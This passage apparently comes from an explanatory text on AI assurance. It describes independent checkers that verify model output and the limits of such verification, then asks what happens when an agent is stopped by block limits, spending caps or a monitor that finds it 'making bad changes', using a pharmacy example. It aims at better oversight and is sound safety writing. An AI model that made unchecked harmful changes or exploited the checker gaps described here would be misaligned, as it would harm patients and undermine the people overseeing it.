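Where a result has a clear test, a fixed program can replace the monitor's judgement. This is a central idea of the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in October 2026. Besides the Simplex layer described earlier, the stack has three parts that prepare a system for use. The first is an architecture that turns a model's output into an explicit description of objects and their relations. The second is testing for failures, and the third is verification, which proves properties of the parts simple enough to analyse. The results supply the Simplex layer's thresholds and safety rules.

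Models can help build all of this, but an independent checker accepts or rejects what they propose. For example, a system called TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a structured form. Conventional software checks the translation and then turns it into simulated driving tests. A checker that rejects a proposal can also return a counterexample for the model to use in its next attempt.

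The same approach suits some software agents. Suppose an agent moves a shop's customer records to a new database. Before anyone deletes the old one, a fixed program can compare every record in the two copies. This check doesn't depend on how the agent did the job, so it would catch a missing record whatever the cause. The approach doesn't work for judging an apology to an angry customer, because no such program can determine whether the apology is appropriate.

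Zheng and colleagues present the stack as a research agenda and report no experiments of their own. They say that thresholds set by testing are not formal guarantees, and warn that a proof can be valid even when the description of the world it relies on is wrong. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the planner may plan correctly for an empty road. Writing the requirements is another unsolved problem, since "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the circumstances. An instruction to free disk space without losing anything important is just as vague.

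### What takes over when the agent stops?

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to approve actions manually. If it is running without a user, it stops. Stopping is reasonable for a programming task because the unfinished work can usually wait.

Stopping is more dangerous when people depend on the agent's service. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 prescription requests a day for a group of pharmacies, and five staff can each handle 60 by hand. If the agent stops, 1,700 requests will still be waiting at the end of the first day. The staff need a way to find the urgent requests, much as Resmed ranked its patients by how long they could manage without a ventilator. They also need to be able to do the work themselves, which becomes less likely the longer the agent has been doing it for them.

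A spending cap can cause such a stoppage, so it needs an early warning like the one on a ventilator's battery. A warning when $10 remains gives five hours' notice if the agent spends $2 an hour, but only 200 seconds during the retry loop described earlier. A warning based on the time left at the current rate of spending is better.

He and Yu want an emergency route that lets people make changes when the panel cannot meet or its models are unavailable. They would restrict who can use it and record every use. The route should not depend on the same model provider, or one outage could stop the agent, its monitors and the replacement together.

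Often the agent does not need to stop completely. If a monitor finds that the agent has been making bad changes, the company could switch it to read-only access. The agent could still look up a prescription for a pharmacist, while staff made any changes themselves. A simple program could handle routine renewals under fixed rules. This would be slower than the full service, but it would leave fewer patients waiting for medicine than a complete shutdown would.
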